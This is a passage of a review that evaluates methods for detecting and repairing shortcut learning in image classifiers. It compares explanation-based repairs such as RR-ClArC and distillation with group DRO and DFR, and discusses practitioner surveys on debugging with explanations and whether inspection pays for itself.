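L_g is the average loss in group g, n_g is the number of its training images, and C is a constant. With C = 1, a group of 8 images has 0.35 added to its loss and a group of 392 has 0.05, so the small group counts for more. The algorithm updates the network on all groups at each step and gives more weight to those with high past losses, which makes training more stable than switching between groups.

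Group DRO stops helping once a network has memorised the eight images, because their loss is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined it with a strong penalty on large weights and with early stopping.

### Nine versions of five datasets

Delzer and Bender wanted to imitate medical projects, with little data and a strong shortcut. They used the artificial squares described earlier and four sets of real images:

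| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| Smiling (CelebA) | The mouth | Opacity of a pasted watermark |
| Blond (CelebA) | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer cells in lymph-node tissue | Colour cast of the hospital's images |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

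They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matches the label in 98% of images, which leaves two minority groups of ten images each. In the asymmetric version, the cue appears in half the images in one class and 2% of those in the other, which leaves one minority group of ten. They left the 1,507 follicle images unchanged. Of these, 117 show small growing follicles and 155 show large immature ones.

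The researchers trained one network on each version and applied every repair to it. DFR, group DRO, the projective repair and RR-ClArC received the true group labels. The table gives each network's average group accuracy on test data before repair, in per cent, and the percentage points that each repair added, calculated from the accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| | Before repair | DFR | Group DRO | Projective | RR-ClArC | Distillation |
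|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
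| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |
| Mean gain, all nine | | 4.2 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 19.4 |
| Mean gain, Squares and Smiling | | 3.0 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 22.8 | 30.6 |
| Mean gain, the other five | | 5.1 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 10.4 |

Delzer and Bender conclude that repairs based on explanations generally did better than repairs that did not use them, and the averages over all nine versions support this conclusion. Distillation ranked first on six versions and second on two.

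But most of the advantage comes from Squares and Smiling, where the researchers created the cue themselves. On the other five versions, where the cue was already in the images, RR-ClArC gained only 1.2 points more than group DRO, and the projective repair gained slightly less. Distillation still led by about four points. The results are also less one-sided for worst-group accuracy, which averaged 22.3% over all nine versions before repair, 35.8% with DFR, 48.4% with group DRO, 47.9% with the projective repair, 60.5% with RR-ClArC and 63.4% with distillation.

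On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, the ranking reversed. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6%, while distillation and RR-ClArC brought no improvement. Delzer and Bender examined the counterfactuals to find out why distillation had failed. The cells had changed in some images, and mainly the colour had changed in others. The researchers had no pathology training, so they couldn't tell whether the images were realistic or correctly labelled, and they found no way to fix the problem.

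### Was it a fair contest?

In these experiments, Delzer and Bender used a second network, trained on balanced data, as the teacher for distillation in place of a human expert. That network had already learned the task without the shortcut, so a developer with its training data would have little reason to repair the biased one. The researchers generated four counterfactuals per image, so a human teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 pictures for each version with 1,000 images. Labelling the original 1,000 images for a known cue would be much less work.

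The teacher also helped distillation when the researchers chose the final network. They chose it by feedback accuracy, which is based on the teacher's judgement of many generated images. For the other four repairs, they used average group accuracy on validation data, which contained only two images per minority group except in the follicle dataset.

The recommended way to use DFR is to retrain on balanced data that the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender had none to spare and used part of the training set. For every version except the follicles, this came to eight images per group, or 32 in total. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, because it had memorised the exceptions, so the loss was close to zero and retraining changed little.

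Delzer and Bender suggest another explanation for DFR's poor result on Squares, which is that simple features such as brightness may be easier to separate in early layers, which DFR does not retrain. Their own results count against this, because distillation also retrained only the last layer, yet it reached 94.5% on the symmetric version of Squares, where DFR reached 52.1%. The frozen layers must therefore have contained the brightness of the small square, and DFR lacked the examples to use it. A fairer test would have given DFR some of the balanced images used to train the teacher.

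Group DRO was also at some disadvantage because developers normally use it to train a network from the start, and here it had to correct one that had already memorised the minority images. The projective repair and RR-ClArC had more settings, and the researchers searched them extensively, trying penalty strengths from 0.1 to 10 million for RR-ClArC. With so few validation images, a long search can easily lead to choosing a network that classifies them correctly by luck. The projective repair scored 76.6% on the follicles, but it would have scored 81.1% with the same settings except for how the concept vector was computed.

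Bender is the first author of the 2023 paper that introduced distillation, and both researchers co-wrote a later paper on the method, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025). The comparison is therefore an independent test of the other four repairs but not of distillation. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the researchers openly report that distillation failed on Camelyon17.

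Distillation is also a doubtful case of looking inside a model, since its explainer can in principle work from the original network's outputs alone. The cleanest comparison between repairs with and without inspection is therefore RR-ClArC against group DRO. Both used the same images and labels, and RR-ClArC did better on eight of the nine versions, though its lead was 1.5 points or less on three of those eight.

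The follicle dataset is the only one whose shortcut the researchers neither created nor strengthened. There DFR had 93 images per group instead of eight, and the network had classified only 81.6% of them correctly before the repair, leaving errors to correct. DFR reached an average group accuracy of 82.7%, against 83.9% for distillation, and had the best worst-group accuracy (70.8%, against 66.7% for each of the other four). These percentages look like fractions of groups of 24 and 27 images. If so, one image could account for either difference. DFR, the least demanding repair, effectively tied with distillation, the most demanding.

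The methods differed greatly in how much computation they needed. DFR has no special settings and finished within a few epochs, and the projective repair usually took one or two minutes. RR-ClArC sometimes needed more than 200 epochs, each 10% to 100% slower than normal. Group DRO often needed several hundred epochs, though it never took more than two hours on these small datasets. Distillation needed the most computation because it had to train an image generator and then produce thousands of counterfactuals.

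### When SpRAy supplies the labels

Developers rarely have group labels outside an experiment, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. If one cluster contains the images where the network used the watermark, developers can label every image in it "bold watermark".

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of Blond, the asymmetric version of Smiling, and the symmetric version of Camelyon17. On Squares the labels were almost perfect. On the symmetric version of Smiling, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the bold-watermark group, but only six of them belonged there, and it missed four others that did. On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, about two-thirds of the labels for healthy tissue were right, compared with half for random guessing.

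The table compares the average gain in average group accuracy on these five versions:

| Repair | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Projective | 13.9 | 10.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 15.4 | 12.1 |

Distillation, which needs no group labels, gained 21.3 points on the same versions. Of the 20 results with SpRAy labels, 14 were worse than with true labels, five were better and one was the same. Only one of those 20 was worse than the unrepaired network, with RR-ClArC lowering the score on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

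The Squares results also give a rough idea of how much chance affects all these figures. The two sets of labels were almost identical there, so each method should have scored about the same with either set. But on the asymmetric version, the projective repair reached 85.2% with the true labels and 76.2% with SpRAy's, and on the symmetric version, RR-ClArC reached 79.6% and 86.8% respectively. A difference of seven or nine points between two methods on a single version is therefore weak evidence that one is better, although an advantage that recurs across many versions is harder to attribute to chance.

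Producing the labels took a lot of work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never found usable groups, probably because the groups differed so much in size, so the researchers drew two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps with different settings and outlined the clusters by hand. The choice of layer mattered most. For Squares, a middle layer gave clearer groups than the last layer before the output, while the other datasets usually worked best with one of the last layers. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably produce better clusters. Those for the CelebA faces were easy to interpret but often clustered poorly, while those for Squares looked worse but clustered well.

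Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and could keep adjusting until the clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the result. But someone who knows the cue could label 1,000 images by hand in under an hour and a half, at five seconds each. In this study, SpRAy worked reliably only for a cue as obvious as a bright background, which a person could have labelled just as easily.

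In some of its failures, SpRAy may have found shortcuts that nobody had planned. In Camelyon17, it grouped together a few images with a black bar across part of the picture. All of them were in the healthy class, so a network could have used the bar as a shortcut. For Blond, SpRAy often sorted the faces by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background, so they did not test whether the networks relied on either. An auditor with no particular cue in mind might have been glad to find them, but might also have stopped there and missed the colour cast, the cue that mattered for most of the images.

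### Larger benchmarks and unlabelled groups

Delzer and Bender cite five benchmark studies, published between 2021 and 2024, that compared many repairs under the same conditions. They describe the results as mixed, with ordinary training sometimes matching or beating the leading methods. As far as they know, none of these benchmarks included distillation or RR-ClArC, so the benchmarks don't directly contradict the 2026 results. But they do give reason to expect a method's lead to shrink when other people test it on other data.

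Simple repairs have also done better with more examples. According to Delzer and Bender, the inventors of DFR used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training set, and retraining the last layer then worked about as well as group DRO. Ravuru and Srivastava also got their best result on online comments by retraining only the last layer. Delzer and Bender say that earlier tests of DFR and group DRO had hundreds of training images in the minority groups, although Waterbirds had only 56 waterbirds on land, while their own study had eight. Explanations may therefore have the largest advantage where minority-group examples are very rare, and a developer who can collect a few hundred such examples may not need explanations.

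That still assumes someone knows which groups to collect. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that any set of two or more groups includes at least one that, if the developer overlooks it, leads to one of two outcomes. Either ordinary training already does as well on the remaining groups as group DRO could, or group DRO can produce a model that does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does. Optimising for the known groups therefore doesn't guarantee protection for the others, though the result doesn't show that every overlooked group suffers.

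Their own repair, MARLA, needs neither group labels nor explanations. It takes an ordinarily trained network and a fifth of the training data, which it has held back, and gives each example i a weight

$$\mu_i\propto e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$$

where p_i is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Examples that the network handles badly count for more. The method then finds the k directions V_k along which the weighted activations vary most, and learns a small correction A that can act only along these directions:

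$$f'(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}a(x)$$

MARLA uses directions in the network's activations, but nobody looks at what those directions represent. Gourabathina and colleagues compared it with 24 other methods on seven datasets, including Waterbirds, CelebA and two sets of hospital records. When no group labels were available, MARLA had the best worst-group accuracy on five datasets and was within 0.9 points of the best on the other two. Its gain over ordinary training was 0.9 points for coronary patients and 6.1 for intensive-care patients.

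These researchers also tested their own method, so the same caution applies here as to distillation. MARLA also might not have helped with datasets as small as those of Delzer and Bender. A fifth of 1,000 images would contain only about two exceptions per minority group, too few to reveal a direction in which errors concentrate. Distillation avoids this limit because it generates new exceptions.

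### What repairs cost in ordinary accuracy

Repaired models normally lose some performance on ordinary test data because the shortcut helped there. *From Hope to Safety* adds that RR-ClArC, like deleting a concept vector, can suppress legitimate features that overlap with the vector.

Delzer and Bender don't report accuracy after repair on data with the original mix of groups, but in some cases their figures put an upper limit on it. On the symmetric version of Squares, group DRO had an average group accuracy of 61.3%, with 50.3% in the worst group. Even if both minority groups were at 50.3%, the lowest possible, the two majority groups could average only 72.3%. The majority groups make up 98% of the original mix, so accuracy on that mix was at most about 72%, compared with 97.5% on the validation images before the repair. Group DRO therefore gained ten points on balanced data but lost at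 least about 25 on ordinary data. Delzer and Bender's plots of the decision boundary also show losses in the majority groups for group DRO, but not for RR-ClArC or the projective repair.

Some repairs that don't use group labels lower both average and worst-group accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues tried invariant risk minimisation, which favours features that predict the label equally well in different environments, on the records of coronary patients. Average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.7%, and worst-group accuracy from 93.3% to 89.9%. Just Train Twice and Automatic Feature Reweighting, which give more weight to examples the first network got wrong, also did substantially worse than ordinary training on these records.

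A repair can also improve ordinary accuracy. On the asymmetric version of Smiling, distillation raised accuracy to at least 84.4% in every group, so accuracy on any mix of the groups must be at least that high. The unrepaired network could not have exceeded 83.2% on data with the original mix, and it scored 77.5% on the validation images. With only 800 training images, it had not learned to recognise smiles very well. The shortcut could not make up for this, because half the unsmiling faces had the same faint watermark as nearly all the smiling ones.

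## Use in practice: practitioner studies, reviews and developers' reports

The trials of repair methods started from a known shortcut in a research dataset. Evidence about systems that companies run comes mainly from interviews and surveys. Engineers in these studies often use explanations for debugging, but the studies don't count the shortcuts the engineers found or repaired.

### Who uses explanations for debugging

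*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) drew on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and they hoped explanations would help. The other 30 or so worked at companies, universities and non-profits, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that develops good practice for the field.

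In this second group, engineers were the most common users of explanations. Before releasing a model, they checked whether the inputs it relied on made sense. Bhatt and colleagues don't report how many interviewees debugged models this way, how many faults they found or how many they fixed.

The interviewees reported deploying only methods that explain one prediction at a time, though some had studied methods that describe a whole model. SpRAy and the ImageNet audits, which found the aeroplane padding and the bird feeders, summarise a model's behaviour over many images, so the interviews provide no evidence that companies routinely used such tools.

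Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Each described a recent project and could choose several answers to many of the questions. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages:

| Answer | Respondents out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Wanted to understand patterns in data | 20 |
| Wanted to increase trust | 20 |
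| Wanted to debug a model | 18 |
| Wanted to comply with regulations | 3 |
| Used attribution | 24 |
| Explanations helped significantly | 15 |
| Explanations helped moderately | 11 |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 15 |
| Had trouble fitting explanations into their workflow | 13 |
| Did not check whether explanations matched the model, or assumed they did | 8 |

Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share who wanted to debug a model would run from about 36% to 70%. Moshkovitz and colleagues also warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. Of the 34 respondents, 26 found explanations at least moderately helpful and 15 didn't know how to check them, so at least seven found explanations helpful without knowing how to check them. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were accurate.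 Ease of use influenced the choice of method for 18 respondents, popularity for 16 and rigorous research for 10.

A survey of people who use explanations can't show how common explanations are among developers in general. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) instead chose participants by job, interviewing 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff who work on news recommendation at nine organisations, including the BBC, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Der Spiegel*. These organisations rarely made explainability a priority, because daily operations came first. Some had built visualisation tools, which mainly helped engineers and newsrooms communicate. One interviewee's organisation had bought a ready-made recommender, and such customers may not have access to the model's activations.

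The sample is small, covers one industry and comes partly from the researchers' own contacts. A poor news recommendation does less harm than a wrong diagnosis, so hospitals and banks may give explanations more attention.

### The most popular method needs only the model's outputs

Shapley values were the most common form of attribution in the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the model's d inputs. Let D be the set of all inputs and v(S) the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The score of input i is

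$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in the output when input i becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. Suppose a loan model predicts a 50% chance of repayment with no information, 70% from income alone, 60% from age alone and 90% from both. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its score is 25. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 40 points, the difference between 90% and 50%.

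One data scientist in the interviews had a model with 60 inputs. Calculating exact Shapley values for such a model would involve 2⁶⁰ subsets of inputs, more than a billion billion, so practitioners use approximations. Like LIME, common approximations need only the model's outputs for altered inputs. The popularity of Shapley values is therefore not evidence that companies benefit from examining a model's internals.

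A company that Bhatt and colleagues call Organisation A explains credit-risk models for financial institutions. Before a model reaches loan officers, risk analysts review its Shapley values to check that it uses the same inputs a person would. The company found that LIME's explanations often didn't match human intuition. Their instability, which other researchers had traced partly to LIME's random sampling, was a technical reason to distrust them. But agreement with intuition is a risky standard for a tool that is supposed to find shortcuts, because an accurate explanation of a faulty model should look wrong. An explanation of the horse classifier that highlighted a copyright tag, for example, looked wrong but revealed the shortcut.

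Bhatt and colleagues report that organisations generally treated expert judgement as the standard for a good explanation, as Organisation A did. In the later survey, 15 of the 34 people compared explanations with expert knowledge. This comparison is useful if a mismatch leads to a test of the model, but harmful if engineers look for a more agreeable explanation instead.

### The cheek-raise detector

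The clearest example of a shortcut in the interviews comes from Organisation B, which detects facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers used gradient-based heatmaps to check, for example, that a smile detector responded to the mouth. They found that a detector for raised cheeks, trained on the same videos with different labels, also focused on the mouth. People tend to raise their cheeks when they smile, so the detector could use the mouth as a shortcut to predict the label.

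Bhatt and colleagues don't report an intervention that confirmed the shortcut. The mouth is a conspicuous part of any face, so the heatmaps may have given a false alarm like those in the watermark experiments. A few videos of people squinting into the sun, with raised cheeks and no smile, would have been a good test. Smiling is an obvious thing to vary in a face, so this test would not have been hard to think of.

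As one countermeasure, the company built models in two stages. To detect drowsiness, it trained separate deep networks for signs that experts consider important, such as closed eyes and yawns, and combined their outputs in a simple model. People can understand that final model, as with the sparse final layers of Wong and colleagues, but the yawn network could still rely on a shortcut. The interviews include no accuracy figures from before and after this change, so the case lacks a measured gain as well as a confirmed cause.

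Organisation B also had trouble with scale. Heatmaps helped its engineers understand false alarms in very small datasets, but the company had about 100 million frames. At one second per heatmap, a person would need almost 28,000 hours, or about 14 working years, to look at them all. The company tried averaging the heatmaps, but its vice president of AI said the result contained little information. A mouth is in a different place in every video, so an average over pixels blurs it. The company considered clustering the heatmaps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the clusters.

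### Bad outputs come first

Engineers often inspect a model only after it has visibly failed. Two developers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) said they first isolate bad cases, such as clearly irrelevant search results, and then use explanation tools to find the cause. DeGrave and colleagues had followed the same order with their COVID-19 networks.

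In this workflow, inspection speeds up diagnosis and may make a repair possible, but it doesn't reveal that something is wrong, so a shortcut that never produces a visible failure goes unnoticed. To find such a shortcut, an engineer would have to examine predictions that look correct, as Bach and colleagues did with the horses.

Companies also rely on checks that involve no explanations. According to Bhatt and colleagues, financial institutions have to put every deployed model through an internal audit. Under American guidance, they should review whether the model is conceptually sound, monitor it after release and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They also want to change inputs slightly and look for unexpectedly large jumps in the output. Several data scientists who did not use explanations wanted an alert when incoming data drift away from the training data, which could warn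 them that a shortcut is about to fail.

The quality team at Organisation E, which moderates posts on internet forums, uses gradients to rank the words in a post by their effect on the score of the predicted class, then alters the highest-ranked words until the classification changes. Ranking the words first saves a good deal of trial and error, because a 100-word post contains 4,950 pairs of words. The changed classification confirms that the altered words mattered. The team wanted to measure how easily small edits can fool the model. A model may fail that test without having learned a shortcut, so these results don't count as shortcut repairs. But the same procedure could expose a shortcut if the decisive word were a name or a nationality.

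Other commercial uses of internal features don't involve a fault. Kareem and colleagues cite work at *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, that used sparse autoencoders to interpret its numerical representations of articles. The features helped with editorial decisions because editors could understand them.

### What the reviews counted

*Beyond Explaining* (Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2022) reviews methods that use explanations to improve models. It reports that practitioners and researchers seldom used explanation tools for anything beyond visualisation, and had only recently begun trying to improve models with them. Its experiments showed that explanations can improve generalisation, but that success depends on the model, the dataset and the explanation method.

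The word "improve" also covers different goals. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) separates methods that make a model generalise better from those that make it easier to interpret. A method of the second kind may produce tidier heatmaps without correcting any predictions, and a count of successful repairs would have to exclude such cases.

Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, give the most detailed inventory. Counting the entries in their tables gives these totals:

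| Entries | Total | Based on explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for detecting shortcuts | 26 | 10 |
| Methods for repairing or preventing them | 68 | At least 10 |

The other detection methods look for examples that a model learns unusually early or easily, alter the inputs, or use causal analysis. Of the repair methods, six penalise explanations during training. At least four more use explanations in other ways, such as choosing which units to remove or sorting images into groups. At least in published research, explanations are therefore used more to find shortcuts than to repair them.

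The review's tables classify methods by technique and have no column for whether anyone has used a method on a product, so they don't show how often commercial models have been repaired. The review also lists 29 datasets for studying shortcuts, nine of which are standard benchmarks with an artificial cue added. One dataset closer to industrial use contains about 2,300 sensor recordings from a metal press. Models trained to predict the quality of the finished part relied on the speed of the press instead of the force it applied. Such a model could fail when the factory changed its production speed, which an engineer could check by running the press at different speeds.

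Steinmann and colleagues point out a weakness in how repairs are measured. Researchers usually test a repaired model on data without the known shortcut, which shows whether the model still depends on it. But the model may have switched to another shortcut that is present in both the training and the test data. A developer who removes a watermark and sees accuracy rise still needs data from a new source to check for such a switch.

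Moshkovitz and colleagues sampled the research literature more widely. They had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, then checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users. It also classified 76% as demonstrating or discussing a concrete practical impact, but discussing a possible use was enough, so this figure gives little indication of how many models anyone repaired.

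The papers also focused on different methods from those practitioners used. Only 18% of the papers were about attribution, which 71% of survey respondents had used, while 31% were about concepts, including sparse autoencoders. Some of this gap is normal, since tools take time to reach practice, but it means that progress in the research literature is a poor guide to what engineers do with their own models.

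### Why published cases cannot give a success rate

A team that finds a watermark and repairs a model has a paper to write. A team that looks through thousands of heatmaps and finds nothing usually doesn't. Suppose that a share r of all audits leads to a successful repair, and that people publish successful audits with probability p_s and the rest with probability p_n. The share of successes among published audits is then

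$$R=\frac{r\,p_s}{r\,p_s+(1-r)\,p_n}$$

If 10 of 100 audits succeed, and half of the successes but only 2% of the failures are published, readers will see about five successes and two failures. A true success rate of 10% will then look like more than 70%. These numbers are invented, but published reports are likely to overstate the success rate wherever failures are harder to publish.

Researchers publish some disappointing results, including the small gains on skin lesions and the weak performance of probes on autoencoder features, but these papers mostly evaluate a method on research data. A company that audits its own product and finds nothing has little reason to report it.

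Companies may also keep successful repairs private, because publishing one would reveal that an earlier version was faulty. Some organisations spoke to Bhatt and colleagues only on condition of anonymity. A shortage of published commercial repairs is therefore weak evidence that companies rarely make them. To estimate the real rate, auditors would have to choose a set of deployed models in advance, inspect all of them and report every result. The ImageNet audits did something similar for the classes of a single research network.

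### Would inspection pay for itself?

Let c be the cost of inspecting a model, L the loss that a repair would prevent, and q the probability that inspection leads to a repair that cheaper tests would have missed. Inspection is worth its cost on average if

$$q\,L>c$$

If an inspection costs $20,000 and an undetected shortcut would cost $1 million, q has to be above 2% for the inspection to be worth its cost. Bhatt and colleagues report no staff hours, savings or customers won that would help estimate these quantities. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed how helpful people found explanations, not how much money the explanations saved.

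Research projects give some idea of how much work inspection takes. Neuhaus and colleagues needed 13 hours for a first check of 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is little time by the standards of a commercial product. But they were examining a well-known network with a method they had developed themselves. Repair requires further resources, and Delzer and Bender found that the amount varied greatly between methods.

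Some evidence suggests commercial demand for explainable models. Organisation A's clients are financial institutions that have to audit their models. Organisation C, which checks applications for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, found that clients wanted a score for explainability as well as measures of fairness and robustness. A supplier that can't provide explanations may lose such customers. However, Organisation C's method works from a model's outputs, as Shapley values usually do, so a competitor could offer much the same service with a model whose internals can't be interpreted.

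Access to internals is more valuable when developers have no data that break the correlation. Marks and colleagues had no such data for their job classifier, and a company that only rents a model through an interface could not have used their repair. Developers can also keep what they learn from inspection to themselves. Three organisations told Bhatt and colleagues they were concerned about privacy, because explanations shown to outsiders can reveal information about the model or its training data.

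The case for spending the money on data is at least as strong. Steinmann and colleagues note that medical datasets are normally cleaned carefully before training, which can remove many shortcuts. Among the X-ray studies, the largest difference on external data came from better data collection, and balanced training data did about as well as SHIFT for the job classifier. Better data can also be reused for the next model, whereas engineers usually have to find and remove an internal feature again in each new network.

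Inspection tools are easy for competitors to copy. Steinmann and colleagues list several existing software libraries for explaining models, and any developer can apply them to its own models. They add that these libraries don't reliably reveal complex shortcuts without further work. A company could therefore gain an advantage from skilled staff, or from a model that is easier to interpret than its competitors', but it would gain little from owning the tools.

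Collecting better data isn't always easier than inspecting the network. Steinmann and colleagues describe collecting data with labelled shortcuts as very resource-intensive, and some of the necessary examples may hardly exist. A hospital can ask another hospital for scans, but if a disease is rare, it may wait years for enough patients whose scans don't fit the shortcut. Looking at what the network uses can take just an afternoon, although the hospital will still need some of those patients to test whether a repair has worked.
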